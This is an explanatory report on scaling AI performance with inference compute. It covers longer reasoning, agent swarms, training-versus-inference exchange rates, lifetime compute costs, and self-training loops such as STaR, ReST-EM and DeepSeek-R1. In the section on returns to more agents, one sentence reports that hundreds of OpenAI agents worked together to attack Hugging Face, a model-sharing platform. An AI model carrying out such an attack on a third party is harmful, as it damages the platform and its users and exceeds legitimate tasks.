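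The two 2026 studies seem to disagree about whether bigger models need fewer tokens. Ruiloba Portilla found that models with more training compute reached a given score with fewer tokens. Eliassi-Rad found that larger models could solve larger problems, with diminishing gains, but that their answers grew with problem size in much the same way as small models' answers did. The choice of models may explain the difference. The R1-Distill models all learned from the outputs of one much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, and they may have copied the length of its answers.

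### Reasoning for longer than in training

Some plateaus may result from how developers trained the models. Tillman argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) that early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 benefited from extra tokens only up to the most they had used on a task during training. If a model had used at most 100,000 tokens per task during RL, giving it a million at deployment would bring no further gain. He believes AI companies have begun to overcome this limit within the past year, though perhaps only in some domains. He calls continued improvement past the training limit "compute extrapolation".

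Tillman sets the limit, N, so that 99 per cent of all training compute goes to tasks that use no more than N each. This stops one unusually long training task from changing the answer. He then measures extrapolation with a ceiling and a slope. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope is the gain beyond N divided by the gain that the earlier curve predicts. If the curve predicts ten more points between N and 10N and the model gains five, the slope is 0.5.

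Outsiders can't normally calculate either number, because they don't know how much compute a company used on each training task. Tillman's account fits Ruiloba Portilla's finding that newer models keep improving up to larger token budgets, although training on longer tasks would also explain that.

Tillman expects the highest ceilings in fields such as mathematics and hacking, where small steps forward are easy to recognise. A model that can't tell whether its latest draft is better than the previous one will gain little from writing another, so a form of the verifier problem arises even within a single chain of thought. Even with a very high ceiling, each equal step of improvement could still take ten times as much compute as the last.

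### More tokens for a model and more time for a person

In a post from autumn 2026, Ord asks whether an AI system benefits as much from ten times as many tokens as a person does from ten times as much time. Suppose a model scores 50 points after one hour and gains five for every tenfold increase in time, while a person scores 30 and gains 15. After ten hours the model still leads, 55 to 45. They are level after 100 hours, and beyond that the person scores higher. A short test would therefore wrongly suggest that the model was better suited to a project of more than 100 hours.

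Ord's Forethought essay on the charts includes a real comparison of this kind from METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems. METR's chart plots scores on machine learning research tasks against the time allowed, and the human line is much steeper than the lines for several Claude models and o1-preview. Those models date from 2024, before the progress Tillman describes, so the chart illustrates a better return on time but doesn't show how large the gap is now.

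Redwood Research points out that longer tasks use more compute even when returns aren't diminishing, so any such comparison also has to keep the task the same.

Very long reasoning is also limited in practice by the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has a window of a million tokens. Past that point, the system has to replace earlier reasoning with a summary, which developers call compaction. In a forum comment, Ord notes that the usual curves stop before this happens, and he guesses that they would bend there and continue with a slightly lower slope. If a system used many millions of tokens and had to compact repeatedly, adding more agents might become competitive with extending one agent's reasoning.

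Using ten agents with 900,000 tokens each wouldn't entirely avoid the problem. None of them could read everything the others had written, so they would have to exchange summaries. Ord thinks this may not be very different from one agent continuing from a summary of its own work.

### Returns to more agents

Running several agents that never communicate is the same as making repeated attempts, so the pass@k formula applies. Agents that communicate might do better, because one can build on another's partial result, but they might also do worse if they all adopt the same mistake.

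Dividing a task among agents mainly saves time, and only on the parts they can do simultaneously. If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, ten agents will finish about five times as fast as one, and 100 agents about nine times as fast. No number of agents can finish more than ten times as fast. Programmers call this Amdahl's law.

In 2026, two very large groups of agents drew wide attention to cooperation among agents. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together in July to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days. The article suggests that such swarms may be a new way to turn compute into performance, as longer reasoning was in 2024. OpenAI's Noam Brown has said that the company now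 sometimes trains models alongside other agents, giving them tools to send messages and encouraging them to achieve objectives together. Earlier attempts at cooperation may have disappointed partly because the models lacked this training.

The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is much more doubtful. He argues that extra agents help with speed, but that their gains on harder problems often diminish very quickly and may stop altogether. By his comparison, studies that predict an intelligence explosion assume far larger gains from parallel agents than experiments have found, though he admits that there is less experimental data than he would like. In another autumn post, Ord asks how a swarm's powers grow as it gains agents.

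Published measurements vary with the task. Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* reports results for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A single agent scored 60.6 on BrowseComp, a test of web research, and a swarm of agents scored 78.4. Moonshot separately reports that swarms can work up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. Web research is easy to divide because different agents can read different pages. Moonshot had also trained the agent that assigns the work, so the 17.8-point gain doesn't come only from using more agents.

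Researchers at NTT Research and Harvard got a much less encouraging result from a game in which each agent saw only part of a national flag and the group had to agree on the country. Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* explains that a game ended when at least 85 per cent of the agents agreed for three rounds in a row, or when it reached a step limit. Groups of sixteen agents did best. Smaller groups saw too little of the flag, and larger ones split into camps whose members confirmed each other's guesses. destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* adds that clear instructions and communication strategies mattered more than the number of agents, and that teams combining different models did better than teams that used only one model.

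Sixteen agents is unlikely to be the best number for other tasks. The flag game requires a group to agree, whereas a group looking for a proof needs only one agent to find it and a proof checker to confirm it. If Naam is right, adding agents will still become a very expensive way to solve harder problems. But it should stay worthwhile up to a much larger number of agents when a reliable check can replace debate among them.

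### What remains after the task

A model's weights stay fixed while it runs, so solving a problem on the hundredth attempt doesn't make similar problems any easier. If another user brings one, each attempt will still have a 2 per cent chance of success, and she will also have to pay for many attempts.

But the developer can save the outputs. It can reuse a stored proof to answer the same question with almost no extra compute. Notes on the method may help with related questions if the model reads them first. If the notes raised the chance of success per attempt from 2 to 10 per cent, 19 attempts would do about as well as 100 did before. But the model would have to read the notes every time, and they would take up part of its context window.

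To make the model better without the notes, the developer has to train it on what it wrote. The verifier's mistakes then matter more, because a wrong answer accepted into the training data can affect everyone who uses the next model, while one accepted at deployment misleads one user.

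## How training compute and inference compute replace each other

A weaker model that computes for longer can often give answers as good as those of a well-trained model that computes briefly. The exchange rate is the amount of inference compute that replaces a given amount of training compute. Researchers first measured this rate carefully in a board game.

### An exchange rate in Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used Hex, the game in which Anthony and colleagues had tested expert iteration. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero networks of different sizes on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards of up to 9 by 9, so he could set perfect play at zero Elo and measure how far below it each snapshot was.

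Ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points when play was between random and perfect. A player with twice its opponent's training compute won roughly two games in three. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

All these networks had trained and played with a search of 64 positions per move. Jones then took snapshots of the networks trained on the 9-by-9 board and varied their search from 1 to 512 positions per move. Many combinations of training and search reached the same Elo rating, and with ten times as much training compute, a program needed only about one-fifteenth as much search to reach it. Search could not be reduced below one position, because the program has to run its network at least once.

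Jones had expected search to take much less compute than training, so he was surprised that the two could replace each other at similar ratios. His explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network across all the positions that might come up.

Similar ratios can still mean very different amounts of compute. Suppose a program has used 10^16 operations on training, where an operation is a single multiplication or addition, and uses 10^9 on each move. Searching 15 times as much adds 1.4 × 10^10 operations to a move. Training ten times as much adds 9 × 10^16, over six million times more. Extra search therefore uses far less compute for one difficult move, but extra training uses less in total after about six million moves.

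### Rates for other methods

In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) looked for similar tradeoffs elsewhere. They fitted curves to data from language models, image models and games, and estimated how far each method could trade one kind of compute for the other before the rate became worse than six to one.

| Method | Largest change in training compute | Largest change in inference compute |
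|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 16 times | 5 times |
| Tree search in Hex | 40 times | 40 times |
| Pruning | about 10 times | about 10 times |
| Many attempts with a cheap check | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| Many attempts with a costly check | 10 times | 28 times |

Pruning removes the weights closest to zero and retrains the rest, which reduces inference compute but can't reduce training compute. Removing a fifth of the remaining weights in each round until a tenth are left takes about 4.5 times the original training compute.

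The two rows for repeated attempts come from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes programs for coding contests. In the first row, a problem counts as solved if any attempt is correct. In the second, the system has to pick ten attempts to submit, so its mistakes in choosing limit the gain. Villalobos and Atkinson had little confidence in the millionfold figure because they had extrapolated over twice the range of their data, and because accuracy on an easier mathematics benchmark stopped rising after enough attempts.

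They also repeated and extended Jones's Hex experiment and found that the exchange rate between training and search changed with the level of play. Weak players needed about 40 times as much search to replace a tenfold increase in training, while strong players needed 13 times as much to replace a 40-fold increase. Near perfect play, the tradeoff disappeared because larger networks couldn't reach that level without search. A single exchange rate is therefore only a rough guide, even within one game.

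Combining methods can extend the range over which training and inference compute replace each other. In Hex, the savings from changing the network's size and from changing the amount of search were almost fully additive. Villalobos and Atkinson expected less from most combinations because, for example, two methods that both shrink the model would interfere with each other. They put the limit at two or three orders of magnitude when outputs can't be checked easily.

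### What reasoning models changed

Chain of thought is missing from the table because Villalobos and Atkinson couldn't measure the rate at which it replaces training compute with inference compute. In 2023, people mostly either asked a model to reason step by step or didn't, so there were too few data points to draw a curve. Developers have since trained reasoning models to use chain of thought, and its length can be adjusted.

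Ruiloba Portilla has since estimated a rate from public test results that include reasoning models. One group of models used 1.6 million tokens over a whole test of graduate-level science questions to score 70 per cent. A group with about ten times as much training compute used 111,300 tokens to get the same score. He describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but those token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, which is almost exactly the rate Jones found in Hex.

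The match is probably partly luck. Ruiloba Portilla compared different companies' models, and for most closed models he had only estimates of training compute. He also counted tokens, although a smaller model uses less compute for each token. Under the standard training recipe, a model with ten times the training compute has about 3.2 times as many weights, so the weaker models would need only about 4.5 times as much inference compute to produce 14 times as many tokens. That would make inference compute a considerably better substitute for training compute than it was in Hex. His figures are useful evidence that language models can trade one kind of compute for the other, but they don't establish the rate.

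The type of training also matters. Ord has estimated that RL training compute must increase 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute.

A theoretical paper, *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), helps explain why the rate at which training and inference compute replace each other should vary between tasks. In its simplified model, a developer can either train on more examples or generate more candidate answers and choose among them with a scoring rule. Generating more candidates is the better use of compute when the scoring rule is good and the task is fairly easy, but the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

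### Ord's rule of thumb

In his Forethought essay on AI governance, Ord combines the two kinds of compute in one formula:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

If each order of magnitude of inference compute is worth 0.7 orders of pre-training compute, using 100 times as much inference would improve a model as much as 1.4 orders of pre-training, or 25 times as much. The factor of 0.7 lies within the range of 0.5 to 1 that Ord takes from Jones and from Villalobos and Atkinson. In his most dramatic example, a model trained with 10^24 operations uses 10,000 times as much inference. This is worth 2.8 orders of pre-training, so the model would perform roughly like one trained with 10^27 operations.

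Ord himself warns against relying on the rule too much. The gain depends on the task, and many methods stop helping long before 10,000 times the usual inference compute. Ruiloba Portilla thinks the plateaus in his data make a jump from 10^24 to 10^27 somewhat less worrying, though he wouldn't dismiss it. Epoch AI also estimates that in many cases the exchange is useful over a few orders of magnitude. The rule is reasonable for a factor of ten or 100 on a task that rewards reasoning, but it is a poor basis for predicting what a model would do with 100,000 times the compute.

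It also leaves out cost, which depends on how often people use the model.

### When deployment overtakes pre-training

Ord's formula for the compute a model uses over its lifetime, C ≈ ND + P + dNI, leaves out constant factors, which we can find by counting operations. To process one token, a model uses each of its N weights in about one multiplication and one addition, or about 2N operations in total. Training also requires working backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust each weight. This takes about 4N more operations, so each training token takes about 6N.

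For D pre-training tokens, P operations of post-training and d uses of I tokens each, the total becomes

C ≈ 6ND + P + 2N × d × I

Leaving P aside, deployment overtakes pre-training when 2NdI is greater than 6ND. The N cancels, which leaves

d × I > 3D

With Ord's figures of ten trillion training tokens and a thousand tokens per use, deployment overtakes pre-training in total compute after 30 billion uses, rather than the ten billion in his simpler version. If 300 million people each asked one question a day, that would take 100 days, or ten days if the answers were ten times as long.

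Actual use has grown enormously. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* cites a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day. At that rate, OpenAI would have needed 300 days to generate 30 trillion tokens, the crossover point for a model with Ord's figures. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Google recently claimed to serve 1.2 billion tokens a second, a rate that would reach 30 trillion in about seven hours. But Google's figure very likely includes tokens its models read as well as those they write, and it covers all of Google's platforms, not a single trillion-weight model.

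A company can nevertheless spend more on development than on deployment. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, spent $142 million on research and development compute and $38 million on inference in the first nine months of that year. The formula covers only the final training of one model, and Epoch AI found that final training runs took only a small share of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, another Chinese company.

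### How the cheaper route depends on use

Suppose that using ten times as much compute for training always cuts the inference compute needed per answer to a tenth, and that three models give equally good answers. The first took 10^24 operations to train and uses 10^15 per answer, the second took 10^25 and uses 10^14, and the third took 10^26 and uses 10^13. The table gives their lifetime totals in units of 10^24 operations.

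| Number of uses | Light training, long reasoning | Medium | Heavy training, short reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 billion | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 100 billion | 101 | 20 | 101 |
| 10 trillion | 10,001 | 1,010 | 200 |

The lightly trained model takes the least total compute for a billion uses, but for ten trillion uses it takes 50 times as much as the heavily trained one. At this exchange rate, when use grows 100-fold, the developer should spend ten times as much compute on training and a tenth as much on each answer.

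In each model's lowest-compute case, the developer uses the same amount of compute for training and inference. Epoch AI proves a more general version of this result. Let T be total training compute and R total inference compute, and suppose that β orders of magnitude of training replace α orders of inference. When total compute is at its minimum, a small shift from one to the other saves nothing, so βT = αR. Training should then get α/(α + β) of the total. That share is 54 per cent at Jones's rate and 59 per cent with Ord's factor of 0.7. Different estimates of the exchange rate thus lead to similar splits, as long as the developer can still replace either kind of compute with the other. If more training can't reduce inference any further, most of the compute for popular models will go to inference.

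How the developer uses the extra training compute also matters. The standard recipe, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, gets the best performance from a fixed training budget by using about 20 training tokens per weight. With ten times the training compute, a developer following this recipe would train a model with about 3.2 times as many weights on 3.2 times as many tokens. Each use of the larger model would take about 3.2 times as much compute. If deployment already accounts for nearly all of a model's lifetime compute, scaling up training this way roughly triples the lifetime total, while making every answer ten times as long multiplies it by nearly ten.

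Developers can reduce the compute needed to run a model by keeping it small and training it on far more text than the recipe suggests, which researchers call overtraining. Meta trained the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on two trillion tokens, nearly 300 per weight. Google used almost 900 per weight for the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models have been halving in size about every 15 months relative to the size the recipe recommends.

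The case for a small model is stronger when it will make many attempts at each problem. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained with the same compute. One had 455 million weights and about 20 training tokens per weight. Another had 37 million weights but trained on 12 times as much text. With equal inference budgets, the small model could make 27 attempts for every two or so by the larger one. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, at least one of the small model's attempts was right for 49.9 per cent of passages, compared with 27.3 per cent for the larger model.

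Small, overtrained models also did best on the other seven tasks. But all the models had under a billion weights, and the tasks were simple. The scoring also counted a success whenever any attempt was right, which assumes a perfect verifier. Without one, the 27 attempts would help much less.

### What changes when the model learns from the search

These exchange rates measure how much a fixed model gains from more search, but not the effect of training the next version on the best moves the search finds. Jones's networks became strong through this kind of training, each learning from its own 64-position searches, so the training side of his exchange already depended on inference.

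In such a loop, the developer uses long reasoning on each training problem rather than on each customer's question. The lightly trained model in the table uses 10^15 operations per answer, so running it on a billion training problems would take 10^24 operations. If training on the results let a new model answer equally well with a tenth of the inference compute, the savings would match the compute used to generate those results after about 1.1 billion answers. Training the new model would take additional compute, and an exchange rate between training and inference compute doesn't show whether a billion problems would be enough to produce such a model.

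The developer can then apply the same amplification to the new model. By Ord's rule, using 100 times as much inference compute is equivalent to increasing pre-training compute by 1.4 orders of magnitude. If distillation keeps half of that gain, each round would add the equivalent of 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training compute without raising inference compute per use, and five rounds would add 3.5. Getting the same gain from a fixed model would take 100,000 times as much inference compute on every use.

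The result in this example depends almost entirely on the assumption that each round keeps half the gain. AlphaGo Zero's network eventually stopped learning from its search, even though the search still found better moves. Jones explains that search takes little compute because each search improves the answer to only one problem. The loop is therefore worthwhile only if training on the solved problems makes the model better at problems it hasn't seen.

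## Training language models on their own successful answers

Since at least 2022, researchers have trained language models on their own correct solutions to problems, and the models have become better at problems they hadn't seen. One round of this usually works, but it is much less clear how many more rounds would help.

### The basic loop

A developer needs a model, a set of problems and a verifier. The simplest version of the loop has four steps:

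1. Run the model on every problem, usually many times.
2. Keep the attempts that the verifier accepts.
3. Train the model to produce those attempts.
4. Repeat with the new model.

The first two steps amplify the model, and the third distils the result into its weights. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) calls a process self-improvement only if it runs without continuous human supervision and each round builds on the last. This loop can meet both conditions, although someone must first supply the problems and the verifier.

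Suppose the model produces an attempt y with probability p(y), and r(y) is 1 if the attempt is right and 0 if it is wrong. With a perfect verifier, the accepted attempts follow the distribution

q(y) = r(y) × p(y) / Σ r(y′) × p(y′)

The sum runs over all possible attempts, so it equals the model's chance of solving the problem. If that chance is 5 per cent, every right attempt becomes 20 times as likely and the probability of every wrong one falls to zero. A model that learned q perfectly would solve this problem every time. But the filter can't add a solution that the model never produced, and a problem with no accepted attempts provides no training data. The model can improve on the problems it didn't solve only by generalising from the ones it did.

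### STaR and ReST-EM

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran an early version of the loop on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. They gave it ten worked examples and had it write a short explanation and an answer for each of 9,741 multiple-choice questions about common sense. They kept the explanations that led to right answers, trained the model on them, and repeated this until the scores stopped rising. They restarted each round from the original GPT-J to reduce overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones.

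The final model got 72.5 per cent of new questions right, 12.5 percentage points more than a model trained to answer without an explanation. A model 30 times larger, also trained to answer directly, got 73.0 per cent. The smaller model wrote out an explanation before each answer, so the reduction in compute per answer was less than 30-fold.

The loop eventually stopped solving new training problems. To get training data from the unsolved ones, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the right answer and asked for an explanation that led to it. They then trained on the explanation as if the model had never received the hint. This helped, but an explanation written to fit a known answer can easily be wrong. When a team mostly at Google DeepMind later tried the method in preliminary experiments, it produced many more solutions with the right answer but faulty reasoning.

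*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) applied a version of the loop called ReST-EM to Google's much larger PaLM 2 models. In each round, a model made 32 attempts at each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems, for a total of 240,000. The researchers trained on at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems wouldn't dominate.

After three rounds, the largest model solved 41.9 per cent of the test problems. A single round with three times as many attempts reached 40.3 per cent, so repeating the loop helped slightly more than sampling more from the original model. The models also learned more from their own solutions than from human ones, even when each training set had one solution for each of the same 5,000 or so problems.

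The method worked less well for programming, where most of the gain came in the first round and the second made the models worse on test problems. Singh and colleagues suspected overfitting, because they had only 2,342 programming problems to train on.

### Reinforcement learning in DeepSeek-R1

STaR and ReST-EM collect a large batch of attempts before each round of training. RL usually updates the model after much smaller batches, so the next attempts come from a slightly better model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used RL alone to turn a base model, one that has only been pre-trained, into a reasoning model named R1-Zero.

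At each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Software compared the final answers with known ones or ran the model's code against tests. The algorithm then gave each attempt an advantage, A, based on its reward r compared with the rewards of the other attempts at the same question:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

It adjusted the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage likelier and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right one gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is right, it gets about 3.9, so a rare success has a large effect. Unlike STaR, this method also learns from wrong attempts. But if all 16 fail, they all equal the average, and the model learns nothing about how to solve that question. (DeepSeek also gave a separate reward for correct formatting, which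 this example ignores.)

R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. On AIME 2024, its average score for a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common answer among several attempts raised the score to 86.7 per cent.

R1-Zero's chains of thought also grew much longer during training. Its score jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200. The rise from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent therefore came partly from improved weights and partly from the extra inference compute used to generate longer answers.

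R1-Zero may not have learned only from its own answers. DeepSeek found that some web pages used in pre-training contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model could have learned from those indirectly. To check whether this mattered, DeepSeek ran the same kind of RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which couldn't have copied o1's reasoning because Alibaba released it before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 per cent for Alibaba's own instruction-trained version. RL can evidently improve a model's reasoning without a reasoning model to imitate, although this model was far weaker than R1-Zero.

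DeepSeek had also tried to copy AlphaGo Zero more closely, but failed. It split answers into steps, searched over them with Monte Carlo tree search, and trained both the model and a second network that estimated how promising each partial answer was. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could branch, which left it stuck on mediocre solutions. The second network was also hard to train well enough to guide the search. Tree search could improve a fixed model's answers, but DeepSeek couldn't use it to improve the model repeatedly. DeepSeek got much better results by checking only the final answer.

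DeepSeek then built R1 by alternating RL with training on examples that included the model's own filtered outputs. The extra stages made the model much more useful but not much better at competition mathematics. R1 scored 83.3 per cent on a test of following instructions, compared with 46.6 for R1-Zero, but its 79.8 per cent on AIME 2024 was barely higher than R1-Zero's score.

### Learning from a stronger model

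DeepSeek also trained smaller models on 800,000 examples generated with R1. To see whether a small model could do as well by learning from its own attempts, DeepSeek ran RL for over 10,000 steps on a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The table compares this model with one of the same size that learned from R1.

| Test | Direct RL | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
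| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Distillation scored higher on every test and needed far less compute, not counting the compute used to train R1. Singh and colleagues had similarly found that a smaller PaLM 2 model improved more when trained on a larger one's solutions than on its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the training problems.

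A model doesn't always learn much more from a stronger model's solutions than from its own. Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, trained Gemma2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, on school mathematics problems. It scored 54.0 per cent after training on 2,000 solutions from a 9-billion-weight model in the same family, and 52.5 per cent after training on 2,000 of its own. When each set contained 4,000 solutions, training on its own gave a slightly higher score.

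DeepSeek's result suggests that distillation is the better way to improve a small model, but it doesn't apply to the strongest model, which has no stronger teacher. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond human intelligence may still require larger base models and more RL.

The smaller models distilled from R1 learned to reason at length, as R1 does, rather than to give short answers. R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, so the 32-billion-weight distilled model takes nearly as much computation per token. A 7-billion-weight version takes about a fifth as much and scored 55.5 per cent on AIME 2024. Developers can thus get much of R1's mathematical ability from smaller models that use less computation per token, but these models still reason at length, whereas AlphaGo Zero's network learned to play well without searching.

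### Reasoning models as a source of training data

In the January 2025 comment that Willison quoted, Branwen argued that every problem o1 solved could become training data for o3. If o1 reaches the right answer after several dead ends, the developer can remove the dead ends and train the next model on the clean solution. That model should reach similar answers more directly. Branwen thought that search improves results quickly and then levels off, at which point the developer needs a better model to guide the search and can train it on the solutions already found.

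If this is right, a company may do better to keep an expensive model to itself. When a model's answers cost 1,000 times the usual price, the company could sell them to the few customers willing to pay. Or it could use the model to train a successor that needs only 100 times the usual compute for the same quality, and then another that needs ten times. The company would still use most of its data centres' compute for inference, but outsiders would mostly see the cheaper final models.

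Branwen was inferring OpenAI's strategy from outside the company, and he acknowledged that the method might produce one sudden jump on benchmarks before progress returned to its usual pace. He wanted to see the skills transfer to very different tasks before ruling that out. Another commenter asked where the feedback would come from when nobody can easily check the answers, as with a summary of a book. The STaR, ReST-EM and R1-Zero experiments don't resolve either doubt, because they mostly trained and tested models on questions with known answers.

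In his Forethought essay, Ord is more specific about what the next model in the loop should learn. After amplifying a model such as GPT-4o through long reasoning, the developer would train a second model to give the same final answers without the hidden reasoning. If this worked, the second model would be more capable than GPT-4o while using the same inference compute per answer. Ord thought each round might take much less time than the gap between major pre-training runs, but also that the rounds might be too slow or too many might be needed.

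For writing without a single right answer, Ord suggests generating many essays, editing them several times, and keeping only those with the most original and important ideas and no detectable errors. A model would presumably have to judge the essays, and it would do so much less reliably than a test suite checks code.

Ord's proposal requires models to skip written reasoning. STaR and R1-Zero trained models to do that reasoning better, so they don't quite test his proposal. Skipping the reasoning may be much harder. A calculation that takes 10,000 tokens of reasoning may not fit into the computation a model does for a short answer, however well the developer trains it. Even AlphaGo Zero's network never played as well alone as it did with search. Branwen's version is less demanding, since the next model can still reason and only has to waste fewer tokens.

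### How much each round has to keep

The gain from repeated rounds depends heavily on distillation continuing to work. Suppose, for illustration, that each round amplifies the model with ten times as much inference compute, a gain of 0.7 effective orders of magnitude by Ord's rule. If distillation keeps half of that gain every time, four rounds add 1.4 effective orders of magnitude without increasing the compute per use.

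Suppose instead that distillation keeps half the gain in the first round, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third, and so on. The table compares the two cases. The "inference needed" columns show how many times as much inference compute a fixed model would need to match the total.

| Rounds | Total gain, always keeping half | Inference needed | Total gain, share halving | Inference needed |
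|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 3.2 times | 0.35 | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 0.70 | 10 times | 0.53 | 5.6 times |
| 3 | 1.05 | 32 times | 0.61 | 7.5 times |
| 4 | 1.40 | 100 times | 0.66 | 8.7 times |

In the second case, the total (0.35 + 0.175 + 0.0875 and so on) never passes 0.7. No number of rounds would help more than a single tenfold increase in inference. The training could still save a great deal of money on a popular model, but it wouldn't give the developer a way to keep improving it.

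Costello and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B in rounds, each time training the latest version on a fresh set of 2,000 of its own correct solutions. They kept the set the same size so that the gains couldn't come from a growing dataset. They tested each version on 500 new problems.

| Round | Right on one attempt | At least one of 20 attempts right |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.9% | 76.0% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 83.0% |
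| 2 | 56.0% | 83.0% |
| 3 | 56.9% | 83.2% |
| 4 | 57.6% | 83.2% |

The gains on one attempt were 10.6, 3.5, 0.9 and 0.7 points, and with only 500 problems the last two are too small to be sure of. A 9-billion-weight model went from 66.4 to 81.1 per cent in the first round and gained only 1.3 more points in the next two. These results are in percentage points rather than effective orders of magnitude, so we can't calculate from them the share that each round kept. They look much more like the case where the gains run out.

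R1-Zero is the best evidence on the other side, because it kept improving over thousands of small updates. But it is also a far larger model and trained on many more problems. DeepSeek's figures imply about 208,000 different questions, compared with about 7,500 in the training set that Costello and colleagues used. R1-Zero could also lengthen its reasoning as it learned, so its steady progress doesn't show that the same loop would keep improving a model if the compute per answer were fixed.

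### New abilities or better odds

Training could raise a model's score by enabling it to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or by making it reliably give correct answers that it previously gave only occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish these possibilities by comparing pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, before and after training.

On a hypothetical test of 100 problems, the base model has a 20 per cent chance per attempt on each of 50 problems, a 1 per cent chance on each of another 30, and no chance on the other 20. After RL, the model solves each of 60 problems 90 per cent of the time and never solves the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves an average of 54 problems and the base model about 10. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model solves about 69 and the trained model 60. The trained model is far more useful to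 someone who wants one answer, but it can solve fewer problems in total.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concluded that real models behave rather like this. It found that current RL methods with checkable answers did not produce fundamentally new patterns of reasoning, and that trained models stayed within the limits of their base models. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarises the earlier paper as finding that RL often raised the score on one attempt, but at large k did not extend the set of problems the model could solve and sometimes shrank it. The set can shrink because the probabilities of all attempts add up to one, so making one approach more likely makes others less likely, including some that would have solved a different problem.

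The 2026 paper attributes the limit to the lack of a training signal from problems where every attempt fails. If a model has a one in 100,000 chance of solving a problem, only about one in 6,250 groups of 16 attempts will contain a success. During RL, the model therefore almost never learns from the problems that would extend its abilities most.

A curriculum could help by starting with easier problems and moving to harder ones as the model improves. If practice on related problems raised the chance of success to one in 100, about 15 per cent of groups would contain a correct attempt, and RL could start to work. The 2026 paper argues that RL with a curriculum can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. The 2025 paper doesn't rule this out. It suggests that the limit may come from poor exploration, or from training on single answers instead of longer interactions with an environment.

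Some earlier results fit the pessimistic reading less well. Singh and colleagues found that ReST-EM raised pass@k at every k they tested, although the gain was usually largest for a single attempt. In the experiment by Costello and colleagues, the share of problems solved at least once in 20 attempts rose by seven percentage points in the first round. But they accepted only answers in the required format, so the model may have gained some of those points by learning to format answers it could already find.

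In the same study, Gemma2-2B got 44.0 per cent of problems right on one attempt and 85.6 per cent within 20 after training on 6,000 human-written solutions. After training on 6,000 of its own solutions instead, it got 51.6 per cent right on one attempt and 81.0 per cent within 20. Training on human solutions seems to have widened the range of problems the model could solve, while training on its own seems to have made it more consistent. This would be expected if self-training mainly makes a model more likely to give answers it can already produce.

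Large values of k can also make the base model look better than it is. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63 per cent chance of including the right one. A fair comparison on such questions requires checking the reasoning as well as the answer.

AlphaGo Zero learned something new even though, in a sense, it never went beyond its starting network. A network that plays at random will, over an enormous number of games, occasionally play one good enough to beat Lee Sedol. Each round of training made good moves a little more likely, and the improvements accumulated until moves that had been extremely rare became routine. The pass@k results are worrying because they suggest that RL on language models hasn't accumulated improvements like this, even when the comparison limits the base model to a number of attempts that researchers can practically run.

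Raising the chance of success still saves every user compute. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from 2 to 87 per cent, one attempt is as likely to solve it as 100 were before. But if the set of solvable problems doesn't grow, each round of training leaves less for the next to gain, and improvement tapers off as the score on one attempt approaches what the base model could reach with many.

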